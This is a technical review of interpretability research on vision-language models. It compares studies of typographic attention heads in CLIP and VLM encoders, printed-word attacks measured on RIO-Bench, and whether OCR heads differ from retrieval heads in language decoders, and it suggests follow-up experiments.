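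A drop in accuracy on clean pictures doesn't prove that a head has a second function either. Dyslexify lowered ViT-L's accuracy on aircraft by 1.7 points, but photographs of aircraft often show an airline's name or a registration number, so some of the drop could come from the model no longer reading that text. Repeating the test with all visible text painted over would separate the two explanations, because any remaining drop would have a cause other than reading.

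Tests of reading may miss a head's second function. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) reports that, in the language decoders of vision-language models, the heads that are best at transcribing text also attend to animals and objects under other prompts. CLIP's image encoder receives no prompt, so a comparable test would have to vary the pictures and the candidate captions. One could suppress each typographic head in turn on text-free pictures and measure the effect on counting, colour, location and style separately.

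## Do the image encoders of vision-language models have typographic heads too?

A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model that answers questions about the picture. A misleading word in the picture can fool these models too. Suppressing a few encoder heads protects CLIP, but in tests so far it has helped vision-language models only slightly. Liu and colleagues tested this suppression on three families of open models in both of their 2026 papers. Accuracy under attack rose by about one to two and a half points in two families and hardly changed in the third.

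### Why the CLIP result may not carry over

In CLIP, a written word in the image can affect the answer only through the class token, and only attention heads can move information about the word into that token. Most vision-language models instead pass all the patch tokens to the language model, which can attend directly to the patches that contain text. Even if every late encoder head were disabled, those patch tokens would still contain the information that earlier layers had added to them.

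Hufe and colleagues describe this as a limitation of Dyslexify for models such as LLaVA and for IP-Adapters, which feed a reference picture to an image generator.

Many of these encoders have no class token, so a head's attention cannot be moved to it. Liu and colleagues instead set the selected heads' output to zero at every position. They also need another token from which to measure attention when they compute nTAS, the score for how strongly text patches influence a head's features. Their July paper uses the first visual token, at the top-left corner, because vision transformers are known to store information about the whole image in redundant patches.

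This is a reasonable guess because the corner is often background, but the redundant patches could be anywhere. If the scoring images were the same as for CLIP, with a strip of text along a random edge, the corner would also lie inside the strip about half the time. A head that only attends to neighbouring patches would then appear to attend to text specifically.

### RIO-Bench

Both papers measure the result on RIO-Bench, which Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) designed in *Read or Ignore?* to test whether a model can read text when a question requires it and ignore it otherwise. For example, a driving system may have to read a speed limit while ignoring an irrelevant word on a wall.

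The benchmark starts from TextVQA, a set of photographs with questions about the text in them. The photographs come from Open Images, which also includes labels for the objects in them, so Waseda and colleagues could add an object question to each one. The validation set has 3,166 photographs.

The object question offers four options. For a photograph of a traffic sign, they might be "traffic sign", "fire hydrant", "house" and "boy". The attack prints one of the three wrong options on the photograph, away from any existing text. The split depends on how closely the printed word is related to the right answer in Open Images' hierarchy of categories:

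- **Hard:** the same parent category ("fire hydrant").
- **Medium:** the same grandparent category ("house").
- **Easy:** a more distant category ("boy").

The unmodified Qwen3-VL-8B answered 96.1% of these questions correctly on clean photographs, 76.8% on the easy split, 74.2% on the medium one and 66.2% on the hard one.

The text questions are the original ones from TextVQA, such as which numbers appear on a sign. In the attacked versions, a language model supplies a plausible wrong answer, which is printed some distance from the text needed to answer the question. "Easy" and "hard" refer to that distance.

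Models should be tested on both object questions and text questions because a model can become robust by losing the ability to read. Waseda and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B only on attacked object questions. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 68.3% to 97.6%, but its accuracy on clean text questions fell from 54.5% to 15.3%. Training on a mixture of object and text questions gave 97.0% accuracy on attacked object questions and 53.2% on clean text questions.

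They also repeated the mixed training on only one part of the model at a time. Training only the language model worked almost as well as training both parts. Training only the image encoder raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on attacked object questions by 10 points, but lowered its accuracy on clean text questions by 8 points. It didn't help Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although three of the four reported scores were identical to the untrained model's, so the training may barely have changed the encoder.

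Waseda and colleagues conclude that the language model largely determines when text is used. This makes sense, because an encoder that never receives the question can't determine whether the text is relevant. Switching off heads in the encoder removes the same information whatever the user asks.

### Small gains in two families

In July, Liu and colleagues selected heads with random directions. In their November paper, they trained dictionaries on each model's own encoder. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, on attacked object questions. The averages cover the three attacked splits.

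| Model | Unmodified, average | July, average | November, easy | November, medium | November, hard | November, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 44.4% | +1.7 | +1.8 | +1.1 | +2.1 | +1.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.2% | +1.5 | +2.4 | +1.1 | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 63.0% | +1.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 70.0% | +1.6 | +1.7 | +2.2 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 65.0% | +1.1 | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.2 | +1.9 |
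| InternVL3.5 4B | 46.2% | – | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 58.2% | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 53.1% | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The two papers' results agree closely on Gemma-3, but the November gains are somewhat larger on Qwen3-VL. The learned dictionaries might explain the difference, as might the images used to score the heads. In November, Liu and colleagues scored the heads on images from RIO-Bench itself and seem to have selected heads separately for each split. They didn't need the answers for this, but they chose the heads using the same kind of printed word that the test uses.

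I wouldn't read much into the difference, though, because results also vary between runs of the same experiment. Liu and colleagues re-evaluated three of the models for the November paper and reported noise of up to 0.8 points between runs. In the second run, Gemma-3 12B gained 1.0 point on the easy split instead of 2.4, and 0.3 on the hard split instead of 1.4. Its average gain was 0.8 points, about half the gain in either paper's main results. Qwen3-VL 8B's results held up better, with an average gain of 1.9 points.

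These effects are much smaller than in CLIP, where Dyslexify recovered about 72% of the accuracy lost to printed words. In the second run, the ablation recovered about 2% of the loss in Gemma-3 12B and 8% in Qwen3-VL 8B. The missing bottleneck is the obvious explanation. If the language model can read the letters directly from the patches, late encoder heads may do little more than move information that is already available to it.

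### Would any heads do?

Liu and colleagues ran one random-head control, on Gemma-3 12B. They drew a single random set with the same number of heads in each layer as their selection and zeroed it in the same way:

| Split | Unmodified | Selected heads zeroed | Random heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.8% | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Easy | 50.7% | 51.7% | 51.8% |
| Medium | 48.6% | 49.7% | 49.6% |
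| Hard | 46.7% | 46.9% | 46.0% |

On the easy and medium splits, the random heads did just as well. Perhaps any slight damage to the late layers blurs small lettering more than large objects, but nobody has tested this.

Zeroing the selected heads did better than zeroing random ones only on the hard split, by 28 correct answers out of 3,166. Most of that gap arose because zeroing the random heads lost 20 answers compared with the unmodified model, while zeroing the selected heads gained 8. Liu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03 for the hard split, which would be about 0.09 after correcting for the three splits. They don't claim that their selection is better than other heads in vision-language models, which seems right.

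The evidence for a real effect is stronger in Qwen3-VL 8B. Liu and colleagues compared answers question by question with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where the model switches between right and wrong. If $b$ answers become right and $c$ become wrong, the test gives the probability that $b + c$ fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly.

With the gated version of the method, which suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large, Qwen3-VL gained 143 correct answers over the three attacked splits ($p < 10^{-13}$) and Gemma-3 gained 104 ($p = 7.6 \times 10^{-5}$). These figures imply that at most about 370 of Qwen3-VL's answers switched between right and wrong, and that around 70% or more of those switches were corrections. They also imply that nearly 700 of Gemma-3's answers switched, and that just under 60% of those switches were corrections. The p-values are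 probably too small because the three splits reuse the same photographs, but Qwen3-VL's gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

That still doesn't show that the selected heads are special, because a random set might have helped Qwen3-VL as well, and the only random control was on Gemma-3. The most useful next experiment would be to test twenty random sets of heads on Qwen3-VL, as Liu and colleagues did for CLIP.

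### What the InternVL result means

In InternVL3.5 8B, zeroing the nine selected heads changed the number of correct answers by at most three on any split. The gated version had no larger effect, even though it suppressed about 1.8 of the nine heads on a typical picture.

Liu and colleagues also trained every dictionary twice and found that the selection was not always stable. For Gemma-3 and Qwen3-VL, the two selections were identical on some splits and differed by one head on the others. For InternVL, the overlap (shared heads divided by all heads in either selection) fell from 1.0 in the shallowest selected layer to 0.25 in the deepest.

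With so few heads per layer, a difference of a few heads can lower the overlap to 0.25. This happens, for example, if one run picks two heads, the other picks three, and they share one. Several heads with scores close to the threshold would be enough to cause such a difference.

Liu and colleagues think InternVL has no localised circuit to find, so the selection of heads is unstable and suppressing them does nothing. Their further claim that InternVL was more robust to begin with is not well supported, because printed words lowered InternVL3.5 8B's performance by 31 to 45 points, compared with 21 to 30 for Qwen3-VL 8B, which benefited most from the ablation. Some mechanism in InternVL clearly lets the printed word affect the answer.

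The other possibility is that the method selected the wrong heads. The dictionaries found text features in InternVL's encoder, including one that responds to typewriter keys, keyboard keys, lettering engraved on bottles and stamped metal. So the encoder represents lettering in late heads, but the answers don't seem to depend on the heads that Liu and colleagues chose. The important heads could be in earlier layers, which the CLIP version of the search leaves out. Several heads could also duplicate one another, or the patches could already contain information about the letters before the selected heads act.

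Liu and colleagues also suggest that InternVL's adapter, the part that hands visual tokens to the language model, may explain the null result. Research on the language-model side gives this some support. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, compared a model's internal activity on photographs containing text with its activity on copies from which the text had been edited out. They found the main directions $p_1, \dots, p_N$ in which the activity differed and removed them from each token's vector $h$ in the language model:

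$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{N} (h \cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

Steinberg and Gal suppressed reading in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-4B. Counting improved from 91.4% to 95.7%, and spatial reasoning fell only from 81.5% to 79.5%. In InternVL3.5-4B, reading depended most on the second layer, and removing a single direction there also lowered counting from 78.9% to 69.2% and spatial reasoning from 69.2% to 25.0%. They attribute the difference to architecture. InternVL feeds all its visual tokens into the language model at the input, while Qwen3-VL also feeds in features from several encoder levels at later layers. They argue that InternVL's single entry point forces text and other visual information to share the same early representation.

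This fits the idea that text is harder to separate out in InternVL, but I find it weak evidence about the encoder. A fall to 25.0% looks like guessing among four options, so removing that direction may have damaged the model's vision in general. Phi-4 also receives all its visual tokens at the input, but after a similar intervention its counting improved and its spatial reasoning got worse. If the difference came from how visual features enter the language model, Qwen3-VL should be the harder one to protect, because features from earlier encoder layers can bypass the late heads.

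Zeroing groups of heads at every depth of InternVL's encoder, including random groups, could help tell the explanations apart. If zeroing some group greatly reduced the word's influence without hurting object recognition, that would mean the original search had missed it; otherwise, a distributed mechanism would become much more plausible.

### Nobody has measured the lost reading

Neither of Liu and colleagues' papers reports how well these models read after the ablation. In July they found changes of −0.3 to +0.6 points on clean object questions, and the November results were similar.

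Accuracy on clean object questions can't replace that measurement. When Waseda and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-13B to ignore text, its accuracy on those questions rose from 92.5% to 96.8%, but it lost most of its reading ability. The encoder ablations are much milder, so the loss may well be small, especially if the language model can still read text from the patches. RIO-Bench already has a text question for each of the 3,166 photographs, so checking would only require running the modified models on those text questions.

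## When a language decoder reads from an image, does it use dedicated heads or general copying heads?

While the language decoder writes an answer, its own heads can pick up a printed word from the patch tokens. Two studies disagree about whether these heads are specialized for the task. Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, describe a separate class of heads for reading text in images, which they call OCR (optical character recognition) heads. Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, conclude that models read text in images with the same heads they use to copy text from a prompt. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two studies count heads, although some heads in larger models do seem to read mainly from images.

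### Heads that copy from a prompt

Both groups compare OCR heads with retrieval heads, which *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified in ordinary language models. The usual test hides a short sentence, such as "The passkey is 3062", in a long irrelevant text and asks the model for the passkey. Each time the model writes a token of the answer, the researchers check which earlier token has the head's largest attention weight. The head scores a hit if that token lies in the hidden sentence and is identical to the one the model is writing. If $k$ is the set of answer tokens and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ hits,

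$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

If each digit is one token and the head hits three of the four, it scores 0.75. A head whose average score exceeds 0.1 counts as a retrieval head.

### The OCR score

Baek and colleagues adapted the same test by rendering the long text as 2 to 12 page images and drawing a box around each character of the answer. A patch counts as evidence if the area it shares with any of these boxes is more than 10% of the total area the two cover. When the model writes a token of the correct answer, a head scores a hit if the patch it attends to most is an evidence patch. The head's OCR score is the share of answer tokens with a hit.

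A head counts as an OCR head if it scores above 0.1 on at least 10% of the 1,200 examples and averages above 0.1 over all of them. On average, 91.3% more heads passed this test than the retrieval test on the text version.

Baek and colleagues compared the two sets of heads using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one set. The similarity was 0.347 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 in InternVL2-8B. They took these low values as confirmation that the two kinds of head are clearly distinct.

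### Masking each kind of head

Baek and colleagues then masked 20 heads of each kind and gave the models four sets of questions. DocVQA asks about single-page document images, and MP-DocVQA asks about multi-page ones. The models received the evidence for the other two sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, as ordinary text. The scores are F1, which measures how well the words of an answer match the reference, from 0 to 100.

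| Model | Questions | Unmodified | OCR heads masked | Retrieval heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | DocVQA | 76.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | MP-DocVQA | 69.1 | 47.7 | 62.4 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Natural Questions | 58.0 | 56.8 | 36.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | HotpotQA | 49.6 | 47.5 | 37.3 | 48.9 |
| InternVL2-8B | DocVQA | 39.1 | 24.2 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
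| InternVL2-8B | MP-DocVQA | 35.0 | 20.7 | 36.1 | 34.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | Natural Questions | 58.3 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 57.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | HotpotQA | 35.8 | 34.8 | 25.7 | 33.5 |

In Qwen2-VL-7B, masking OCR heads mainly hurts performance on questions about images, while masking retrieval heads mainly hurts performance on questions about text. This is good evidence that the strongest heads of the two kinds differ. The separation isn't complete, because masking the retrieval heads also lowers the score on DocVQA, an image benchmark, by 9 points. In InternVL2-8B, masking retrieval heads doesn't change the Natural Questions score, so only HotpotQA shows that masking them mainly hurts performance on text.

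Masking ten OCR heads in Qwen2-VL-7B left the DocVQA score at 73.9, about the same as masking ten random heads (74.2). The damage appeared suddenly when more OCR heads were masked. Backup heads like those found in language models could explain this, since they would compensate until they were masked too.

Another experiment by Baek and colleagues suggests that the strongest retrieval heads, which copy text, also read from images, but that the strongest OCR heads hardly copy text at all. The researchers had Qwen2-VL-7B reason in writing about pictures of book covers before answering. Its ten strongest OCR heads averaged 0.40 for reading from the image, but only 0.01 for copying from the written reasoning into the answer. Its ten strongest retrieval heads averaged 0.47 for copying and 0.29 for reading.

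### Characters that look alike

Baek and colleagues also replaced the passkeys with single characters, from 0 to 9 and a to z, and listed the five highest-scoring heads for each. Characters with similar shapes had heads in common. The lists for "1" and "i" share four heads, and those for "9", "g" and "q" share three. Baek and colleagues suggest that the image encoder produces similar vectors for similar shapes, which activate the same heads in the decoder.

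The explanation is plausible, but the overlap needs a baseline. Two of the shared heads, head 8 in layer 3 and head 8 in layer 14, respond to "1" and "i" as well as to "9", "g" and "q". Without them, "1" and "i" share two heads, and "9", "g" and "q" share one. Comparing the average overlap for similar-looking characters with the average for all other pairs would show how much shape matters.

### Transcribing whole pages

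Huangfu and colleagues asked models to transcribe everything visible instead of finding one answer. They began with three models built for OCR (GLM-OCR, MinerU2.5 and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6) and scored each head on running text, tables and formulas. Ablating the 20 highest-scoring heads usually did far more damage than ablating random heads from the same layers. In PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, the error in transcribed text (roughly the share of characters that someone would have to change) rose from 0.02 to 0.62, but stayed at 0.02 when random heads were ablated. The effect was much weaker in MinerU2.5, where the error rose from 0.03 to 0.07.

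They then searched two general models, Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B, for OCR heads and, separately, for retrieval heads. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the top 20 OCR heads and the top 20 retrieval heads shared 13 heads for running text, 17 for tables and 15 for formulas. Two random sets of 20 from the model's 336 heads would share about one. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the overlaps were 15, 15 and 13.

Ablating either set in Qwen2-VL-2B also damaged the other task:

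| Heads ablated | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 best retrieval heads | Text transcription, error | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 20 best retrieval heads | Table transcription, similarity to the original | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| 20 best retrieval heads | Formula transcription, similarity to the original | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| 20 best OCR heads for text | Copying from a text prompt, recall | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| 20 best OCR heads for tables | Copying from a text prompt, recall | 0.91 | 0.40 |
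| 20 best OCR heads for formulas | Copying from a text prompt, recall | 0.91 | 0.25 |

The result for tables is the weakest, because ablating random heads also reduces similarity there. In a separate test on a slightly different selection of tables, ablating 20 random heads from the same layers lowered the similarity from 0.61 to 0.39. Huangfu and colleagues report no random-head result for copying from a prompt.

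Damage in both directions is also less surprising because the two sets share 13 to 17 of their 20 heads, so ablating one removes most of the other. Ablating only the heads that the sets don't share would be more informative. If ablating the 7 heads found only in the text-OCR set damaged transcription but not copying, those heads would be dedicated to reading in the way that Baek and colleagues describe.

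Results from Qwen3-VL-2B give some evidence for this kind of partial separation. Ablating its 20 best OCR heads did not change its ability to copy from a prompt. Huangfu and colleagues then ablated 27 of the 448 heads, about the same share as 20 of 336. Ablating the heads for tables lowered recall from 1.00 to 0.41, and ablating those for formulas lowered it to 0.34, but ablating the heads for running text lowered it only to 0.97. Conversely, ablating 27 retrieval heads raised the error in transcribed text from 0.01 to 0.17. So in this model, retrieval heads matter for reading running text, but the best heads for running text hardly matter for copying from a prompt.

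### Swapping a digit without moving the attention

Overlap and ablation don't show what the shared heads pass on. To find out, Huangfu and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in a single character, for instance "Score = 3" and "Score = 8". They used only pairs that Qwen2-VL-2B read correctly, with identical output up to that character. While the model was reading the "3" image, they changed what each shared head copied from the patches of the digit, a technique called value patching. If $E$ is the set of those patches, $A_j$ and $v_j$ are the head's attention weights and value vectors in the "3" image, and $v'_j$ are its value vectors in the "8" image, the altered output before the output projection is

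$$\tilde{o} = \sum_{j \notin E} A_j v_j + \sum_{j \in E} A_j v'_j$$

The head looks where it looked before, but finds an 8 there. The outcome is the change in the logit (the model's raw score for a possible next token) of "8" minus the logit of "3". Huangfu and colleagues averaged it over both directions of each swap:

| Content | Pairs | Shared heads | Random heads from the same layers | Shared heads, distant patches |
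|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running text | 184 | 4.48 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Tables | 105 | 2.43 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Formulas | 128 | 2.50 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Adding 4.48 to the logit difference multiplies the odds of the swapped-in character by about 88, but the swap never changed which character the model preferred. In one example the difference went from −11.9 to −6.8, which still favours "3" by more than 800 to 1. Heads outside the patched group still received the original digit, and they probably account for the remaining preference.

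The main result is convincing because all 417 pairs shifted the right way in both directions. The shared heads carry the character's identity, not just its position. The comparisons are less informative than they look. Random heads mostly don't attend to the digit, so swapping its value vectors could hardly have changed their output. The last column, where the swap affected patches far from the digit, was almost certain to be zero because the two images are identical there. A fairer test would vary a second character elsewhere in the image and check that swapping it doesn't affect the current output.

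The experiment also tested only the heads on both lists. Patching the heads that rank high for OCR alone would show whether they also pass on characters, and how strongly.

### Are the shared heads just important for vision?

To test whether the heads that matter for reading and copying also matter more generally, Huangfu and colleagues used POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. They ablated the heads that passed the score thresholds for both tasks: 12 for text, 15 for tables and 6 for formulas. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.6 points, not significantly more than when they ablated random heads from the same layers.

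The POPE results rule out a general loss of vision, but deciding whether there is a dog in a picture requires little searching or copying. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*. They put the same six-digit number into a long video, either as speech or as a banner on the screen, and looked for the heads that attended to it. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, they ablated 14 heads that ranked among the top 20 for both versions. Compared with ablating random heads, this lowered the score by 22 more points on visual mathematics problems and by 16 more points on a test of spatial and other visual skills. So heads that help a model find a number on a screen can also be useful for tasks other than reading, even if recognising an object doesn't require them.

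### What training for OCR changes

Training models for OCR changed few of their best heads, though it might have created new ones if reading needed its own heads. Huangfu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B on 12,000 OCR examples and repeated the search. For each kind of content, 18 of the 20 best heads stayed the same. In Qwen3-VL-2B, 17 stayed the same for text, 20 for tables and 19 for formulas.

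Training changed the importance of individual heads. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the top 20 heads' share of the total OCR score for running text rose from 69% to 72%. In Qwen3-VL-2B, Huangfu and colleagues separately ablated the 20 heads that ranked highest for text before training and the 20 that ranked highest after it. In both the original and the trained model, ablating that model's own top 20 did more damage than ablating the other set. They conclude that training adjusts how much an existing set of heads contributes instead of building a new one.

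That conclusion holds for this amount of training, but the test is weak. Both models could already transcribe text, so more training was unlikely to produce new heads for it. Qwen3-VL-2B's text error was 0.016 before training and 0.017 after. Only its tables clearly improved, with their similarity to the original rising from 0.79 to 0.92. The comparison also covers only OCR heads before and after training, so it doesn't show whether those heads remained equally good at copying from a prompt. A model trained to read pages from the start, without a language model's existing heads, would be a better place to look for dedicated heads.

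### Similar overlaps, opposite conclusions

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Jaccard similarity can't reach 1 when one set is larger than the other, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one. If there are $r$ OCR heads for every retrieval head, the share of retrieval heads that are also OCR heads is

$$s = \frac{J\,(1+r)}{1+J}$$

The average reported by Baek and colleagues, 91.3% more OCR heads than retrieval heads, gives $r = 1.913$. The highest possible similarity is then 1/1.913, or 0.52. For the measured 0.347,

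$$s = \frac{0.347 \times 2.913}{1.347} \approx 0.75$$

About three quarters of the retrieval heads in Qwen2-VL-7B would therefore also be OCR heads. For example, if 100 retrieval heads and 191 OCR heads had 75 in common, there would be 216 distinct heads, and the shared fraction would be 75/216, or 0.347.

This calculation depends on the set sizes, and Baek and colleagues don't report its result. The 91.3% is an average over models, and they don't give numerical totals for Qwen2-VL-7B. They mention 10 OCR heads in layer 14 and 11 in layer 22, so the model has at least 21, but this doesn't determine the ratio. It is safer to say that the two sets share at least 52% of the heads in the smaller one, which follows from a similarity of 0.347 whatever the set sizes. In InternVL2-8B, the same reasoning gives an overlap of about 34% of retrieval heads with the average ratio, and at least 23% of the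 smaller set without it.

The figures that Huangfu and colleagues report can be converted in the same way. They found 31 retrieval heads in Qwen2-VL-2B and 30 in Qwen3-VL-2B, and they give the percentage of OCR heads that fall within each set. The Jaccard values in their rows are calculated from those numbers, and the percentages in the first two rows assume the average ratio:

| Study | Model and task | Jaccard similarity | OCR heads that are also retrieval heads | Retrieval heads that are also OCR heads |
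|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B, passkeys and sentences | 0.35 | about 39% | about 75% |
| Baek and colleagues | InternVL2-8B, passkeys and sentences | 0.13 | about 18% | about 34% |
| Huangfu and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B, text | 0.38 | 92% | 39% |
| Huangfu and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B, tables | 0.47 | 94% | 48% |
| Huangfu and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B, formulas | 0.19 | 86% | 19% |
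| Huangfu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-2B, text | 0.54 | 74% | 67% |
| Huangfu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-2B, tables | 0.65 | 85% | 73% |
| Huangfu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-2B, formulas | 0.45 | 83% | 50% |

Huangfu and colleagues found an overlap of 0.38 for running text in Qwen2-VL-2B, almost the same as the 0.35 that Baek and colleagues took as proof of separate heads. Among the larger models, InternVL2-8B is the outlier at 0.13, but that is still several times the overlap expected from random sets of heads of a plausible size, about 0.03.

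### What counts as a hit

Baek and colleagues found more OCR heads than retrieval heads, while Huangfu and colleagues found fewer. Both used a cut-off of 0.1, so the definition of a hit is a likelier explanation for the disagreement than the cut-off.

The retrieval score requires a head to attend to the exact token that the model is writing. Baek and colleagues define their OCR score to accept attention to any patch of the answer. A head that keeps attending to the "3" while the decoder writes "3062" would get an OCR score of 1 on an image, but the same behaviour on text would get a retrieval score of 0.25. Huangfu and colleagues accept only the patches of the characters in the current token, which is much closer to the retrieval test.

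The difference shows in Qwen2-VL-2B, which both groups examined. Baek and colleagues counted 11 of the 12 heads in layer 17 as OCR heads, plus 8 more in layer 22. Huangfu and colleagues found about 13 for running text in the whole model, or 17 on another selection of pages. The tasks also differ, so the definition may not explain the whole gap, but Baek and colleagues' test isn't very selective, since nearly every head in layer 17 passes it.

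The looser definition might also explain why Baek and colleagues found that an OCR head tends to score on most of an answer or none of it, whereas a retrieval head often scores on only part of it. A head that simply keeps attending to the answer's location would produce this all-or-nothing pattern. Rescoring the heads of Qwen2-VL-7B with a separate set of patches for each character would show whether the definition is responsible.

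Model size could also matter. A model with 336 heads may have to reuse them more than Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 784, or InternVL2-8B, which has 1,024. Masking 20 heads also removes 6% of the heads in the small model but only 2 to 3% in the larger ones, so it isolates the strongest heads better in the larger models.

### Comparing sets of equal size

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, avoided unequal sets by always taking the top 5% of heads. They hid a sentence in a long mixture of text and pictures, either as text or rendered as an image, and measured how much the words of the question attended to it. They subtracted the attention measured when the question was "N/A", to exclude heads that attend to the sentence regardless of the question. On average across six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, 79% of the heads were the same for text and rendered text,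 but only 51% were the same for text and pictures without text.

Larger models therefore also share heads extensively between text and images. Which heads a model uses seems to depend more on the information being retrieved than on whether it arrives as text or pixels. Wang and colleagues found the same for sound, with 69% to 83% of the top heads shared between spoken digits and digits shown on screen.

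Both studies measure attention from the question, though, so they identify heads that help the model find the evidence. The heads that copy it out character by character could be more specialised. The measured overlap can also depend on how heads are ranked. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) compared heads for citing text with heads for citing images in long documents, and found more overlap when it ranked heads by causal influence than by average attention.

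Ranking heads by attention has the same weakness in a decoder as in CLIP. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied how models pick the right picture out of several. It ranked heads by attention to the right picture, then by how well a small trained network could identify that picture from the head's output alone. The two top-100 lists had only 35 to 47 heads in common. Ablating heads on both lists did the most consistent damage. Lists of OCR heads chosen by their strongest attention probably also include some that pass on little information. Value patching shows that the shared heads pass on characters as a group, but not that each of them does.

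Outside Baek and colleagues' work, the best evidence for some dedicated heads comes from Steinberg and Gal. They ranked 720 decoder heads by how much more attention each gave to text than to background, and ablated the top 93. Reading accuracy fell by 8.2 points and counting improved by 5.0, whereas ablating random sets lowered reading by 2.1 and counting by 6.8. So a group of heads can contribute to reading without being needed for counting. The drop in reading accuracy is small for 93 heads, perhaps because how much a head attends to text is a poor guide to whether it copies text.

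The evidence favours a large shared group of heads that find and copy content from both text and images, plus some heads that work mainly on images. The shared group is well supported in models of several sizes. The evidence for the image-focused heads rests mostly on Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, and on a lenient way of counting hits.

### Why decoder heads can't settle the question for CLIP

A decoder head works on patch tokens that the image encoder has already processed. By the time the head copies a "3", the encoder may have done the difficult work of turning strokes into a representation of the digit. The decoder could therefore use general copying heads even if reading in the encoder is highly specialised. Similar-looking characters share heads, but this doesn't help to locate that step, because Baek and colleagues trace the similarity back to the encoder.

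The decoder also usually begins as a language model, so it has retrieval heads before it ever receives an image. Li and colleagues found that 46 of the 58 top text-retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B were already top heads in Qwen3-8B, the language model it builds on. Reusing these heads is an easy way to read printed text in images. CLIP's image encoder had no such heads to reuse because it learned from pictures and never received text tokens.

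The OCR score and the retrieval score can't be applied to CLIP's image encoder, because both measure where a head attends while the model generates a particular token, and the encoder doesn't generate tokens. Its heads copy information into a class token that has to work for every possible caption. We need to test the encoder itself to learn whether these heads respond only to text, are used only for reading, or are necessary for it.

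Value patching could be adapted for this. One could print "pot" on a photograph and "pan" in the same place and font on a copy, then run the model on the "pot" version, keeping the typographic heads' attention fixed but replacing their value vectors at the text patches with those from the "pan" version. If the image vector moved from the caption for "pot" towards the one for "pan", those heads would be carrying the identity of the word, not just a signal that the picture contains writing.
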